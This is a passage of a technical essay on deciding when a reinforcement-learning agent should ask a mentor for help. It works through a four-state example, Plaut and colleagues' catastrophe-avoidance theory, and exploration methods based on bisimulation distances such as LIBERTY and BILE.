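The 1% candidate passed the test because a state score averages over actions. The agent can avoid this by drawing its action first and then scoring the state and action together. If later actions follow the candidate policy, the distance between pressing in t and pressing in s is 9, while the distance between waiting in t and waiting in s is 0.74. So the agent waits without help and asks only when it is about to press, which happens on one step in a hundred. With d~ as a state score, it would ask at every step.

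A workable order is:

1. Work out the candidate policy and draw an action from it.
2. Defer if there is no record of that action in this state or close to it.
3. Otherwise, find the distance under the candidate policy to the nearest known pair with the same action, and defer if it exceeds τ.
4. After every policy update, discard the stored scores.

The last step matters because a score of 0 for t, computed under the always-wait policy, is still in memory when the agent switches to the always-press policy.

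The 2025 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues also chooses the action first. It counts only the mentor's answers as familiar cases, not the actions the agent took without help. The agent does not observe rewards, so it could not detect that a press in t had gone wrong. If its own actions counted, that mistaken press would make the next press in a similar state look familiar.

### What the rules cost

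With 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, cutting the error in d^π a hundredfold takes about 4.4 × 10¹¹ operations, and the agent has to repeat this after every policy update. Computing the metric d~ takes ten times as many operations, but the agent only has to do it once because d~ stays the same when the policy changes. After ten updates, computing d~ once has taken no more operations than recomputing d^π each time.

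Starting from the old distances helps if the policy has barely changed. If the old distances are within 1 of the new ones, reducing the error to 0.1 takes 22 rounds instead of 44. Scoring state-action pairs takes more computation, since 1,000 pairs have a million distances between them, compared with 10,000 for 100 states.

Asking for help also takes the mentor's time, which can be counted as a penalty in units of reward. Suppose the agent believes that pressing in t leads to H with probability p and to G otherwise. Pressing is then worth 9.5 − 9p on average, and waiting is worth 5. Following a mentor who knows the answer is worth 9.5 − 4.5p on average, before subtracting the penalty. If p = 0.1, the agent would press without asking, so asking is better if the penalty is less than 0.45. A distance threshold τ includes neither p nor the penalty, so whoever chooses τ has to allow for both.

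### Theory that relies on similar states

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues treat the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. With m(x) for the mentor's action in x and μ for the payoff, the local generalization assumption described earlier is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

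Both actions in the formula are the mentor's, and both payoffs are for the agent's current state x. The agent's own policy does not appear, so the agent can change it without affecting the assumption.

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own correct action. The wrong action is only slightly worse, but the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. With 1,000 sections, L = 1 and a million steps, a wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that step by 0.00025 on average. An agent that has asked in hardly any section guesses wrong about 500,000 times, so its overall chance of survival is about e^−125.

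The paper's positive result therefore adds another assumption: the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in the class, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and uses the weights to propose actions. This learning limits the number of mistakes. The distance check limits the loss from each mistake to at most L times the threshold, because the agent acts alone only when it is within the threshold distance of a state where the mentor took the same action.

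The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to Markov decision processes in which some mistakes are permanent. The assumption is now that copying the mentor's action from x′ into x changes the distribution over next states by at most L · ‖x − x′‖ in total variation. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and each follow their own path, so if the agent enters H while the mentor goes to G, every later step counts against the agent.

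The proof splits the shortfall in reward into two parts: the agent may be in worse states than the mentor, and it may choose worse actions in the states it reaches. One small mistake can affect all later rewards, so the total shortfall over T steps can be about T times the accumulated shortfall from worse actions alone. To keep the average shortfall small, the threshold has to shrink as T grows. Plaut and colleagues set it to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions in the description of a state. The agent also asks for help at random times, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times on average, to keep learning the mentor's policy.

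| Dimensions, n | Threshold for T = 1,000,000 | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 |

The agent asks questions about unfamiliar states in addition to these. The share of steps on which it asks a question falls towards zero as T grows, but very slowly in high dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that starting with an existing dataset could reduce the number of questions. This slow decline is also the best argument for a behavioural distance, which could ignore most of the details in an image and leave far fewer dimensions to cover.

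### Do the behavioural distances satisfy the assumption?

According to the 2024 paper, any metric could replace the Euclidean one. But neither d^π nor MICo satisfies the assumption in general, even when π is the mentor's own policy. States s and w are at distance 0 under the mentor's policy, yet copying the press from s into w loses 9. No constant L is large enough to cover that loss, because L times 0 is still 0.

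The metric d~ does better if the mentor is optimal. Copying the best action loses at most 2 · d~, as shown earlier, so the payoff version holds with L = 2 when payoffs are optimal action values. For the transition version, let g be the smallest gap in value between the best action and any action with a different effect. If the mentor's actions in two states differ in effect, d~ between those states is at least g/2. Total variation never exceeds 1, so L = 2/g is enough. In the original four-state problem, the smallest gap is in s, where pressing is worth 9.5 and waiting once first is worth 9.05, so g = 0.45 and L is about 4.4.

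This argument fails for a suboptimal mentor, which the theory of Plaut and colleagues allows. Such a mentor might wait in s and press in an exact copy of s. The distance d~ between s and its copy is 0, but the two actions lead to different states.

A distance that compares the mentor's actions directly, like the one Agarwal and colleagues used in the jumping game, avoids these failures. If it adds 1 whenever the mentor's actions differ, the transition version holds with L = 1. But to compute it for a new state, the agent has to know what the mentor would do there, which is what it would be asking the mentor.

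Another problem is that the proof counts how many questions it takes to cover the state space under one fixed distance. If the agent recomputes its distances for each new candidate policy, states that were covered may become unfamiliar again, and the count no longer holds. So the candidate-policy rule, which did best in the four-state problem, has no guarantee of this kind. The theory also requires exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

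### Behavioural distances as novelty signals

Researchers have tested these distances as measures of novelty mainly in exploration, where an agent gets a bonus for reaching new states. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric*, introduced a method called LIBERTY in 2023. It adds a third term to d^π: the difference between the actions that a learned model infers from the transitions out of the two states. The bonus for moving from x to x′ is

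γ · d(x′, x₀) − d(x, x₀)

where x₀ is the initial state. The agent therefore earns more for moving away from where it started.

LIBERTY was tested on six simulated robots with ten random seeds, with the accumulated reward delivered only every 10 to 40 steps. It scored highest in nine of the 12 cases with delays of 10 or 40 steps. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, with a delay of 10 steps, LIBERTY scored 2,973 and RIDE, a method based on Euclidean distance between embeddings, scored 2,467. Removing LIBERTY's action term, which leaves plain d^π, lowered its score to 1,783. Plain d^π beat RIDE in only two of the 12 cases, so most of LIBERTY's advantage seems to come from comparing actions.

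The extra term helps with deference only where the policy acts differently in the two states. It would separate s from w under the mentor's policy. Under the always-wait policy, the inferred action is the same in s and t, so their distance remains 0.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers reports much weaker results on harder tasks. In *Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues report success rates for LIBERTY of 0.73 on robot manipulation, 0.13 in realistic indoor scenes and 0.00 in MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles. RIDE, which also counts visits to each state, reached 0.93 in MiniGrid, but 0.00 without the count. A record of what the agent has seen can therefore matter more than the distance, which supports keeping a separate check for missing outcomes.

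The follow-up's own method multiplies a behavioural distance by a factor that grows when several learned reward models disagree. Disagreement is a reasonable sign of missing data, but a deferring agent should not multiply it by the distance. Either signal alone should be enough to make the agent ask for help, but a distance of 0 would cancel any amount of disagreement.

*BILE*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, adds the error in predicting the next state to the distance, so even a state's distance from itself is positive while the agent predicts badly there. This would be useful for deciding when to defer, but the agent can measure the error only for actions it has taken. Before its first press in t, it has no observed next state to compare with its prediction.

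*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, from February 2026, uses a similar bonus but measures distance from the average of a batch of recent transitions instead of from the initial state. On six image-based robot manipulation tasks with rare rewards, its agent had the highest success rates, including 87.9% for pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% for pushing one back. These results rest on three seeds per task. Measuring from the average also worked better than measuring from the initial state or a random one.

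In mazes without any reward, the agent visited 87% of one layout in 100,000 steps, averaged over ten seeds, compared with 71% for the best competitor. In the hardest layout, the figures were 47% and 46%. These results are weak evidence about behavioural similarity, because with no rewards to compare and no learned representation, the bonus mainly reflects how far the agent's predicted next position is from the average one.

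### From exploration to deference

An explorer moves towards states with a high score, while a deferring agent asks the mentor for help in them, so the same error affects the two differently. If a dangerous state's score is too low, the explorer misses a bonus, but the deferring agent acts there without help. If a harmless state's score is too high, the explorer wastes some steps, and the deferring agent asks for help it doesn't need.

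The bonuses in LIBERTY and the February 2026 paper are also less sensitive to errors in the distance than a deference rule is. Each bonus is a discounted difference between successive distances, so over a long run the intermediate distances cancel and only the one at the start remains. If the distance is fixed, the bonus cannot change which policy is optimal, however inaccurate the distance is, though errors can still slow learning. In a deference rule, an error that moves the score of t from 9 to 0 changes the decision immediately. A distance can therefore give good exploration results and still be unsafe for deciding when to ask for help.

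No published experiment appears to have tested π-bisimulation or MICo as a trigger for asking a mentor for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) comes closest, but it uses the agent's confidence instead of a behavioural distance. A weak agent trained on one version of CoinRun, a platform game, plays an altered version with an expert agent as its mentor. Under one rule, it asks for help when the probability of its most likely action is below the 20th percentile of the values seen in the original version.

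Asking in this way always improved the weak agent's performance, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent could make a mistake before it began asking repeatedly, which the paper describes as a serious weakness. In the four-state problem, an agent that asks only after a bad press is already in H, where its choice of action makes no difference.
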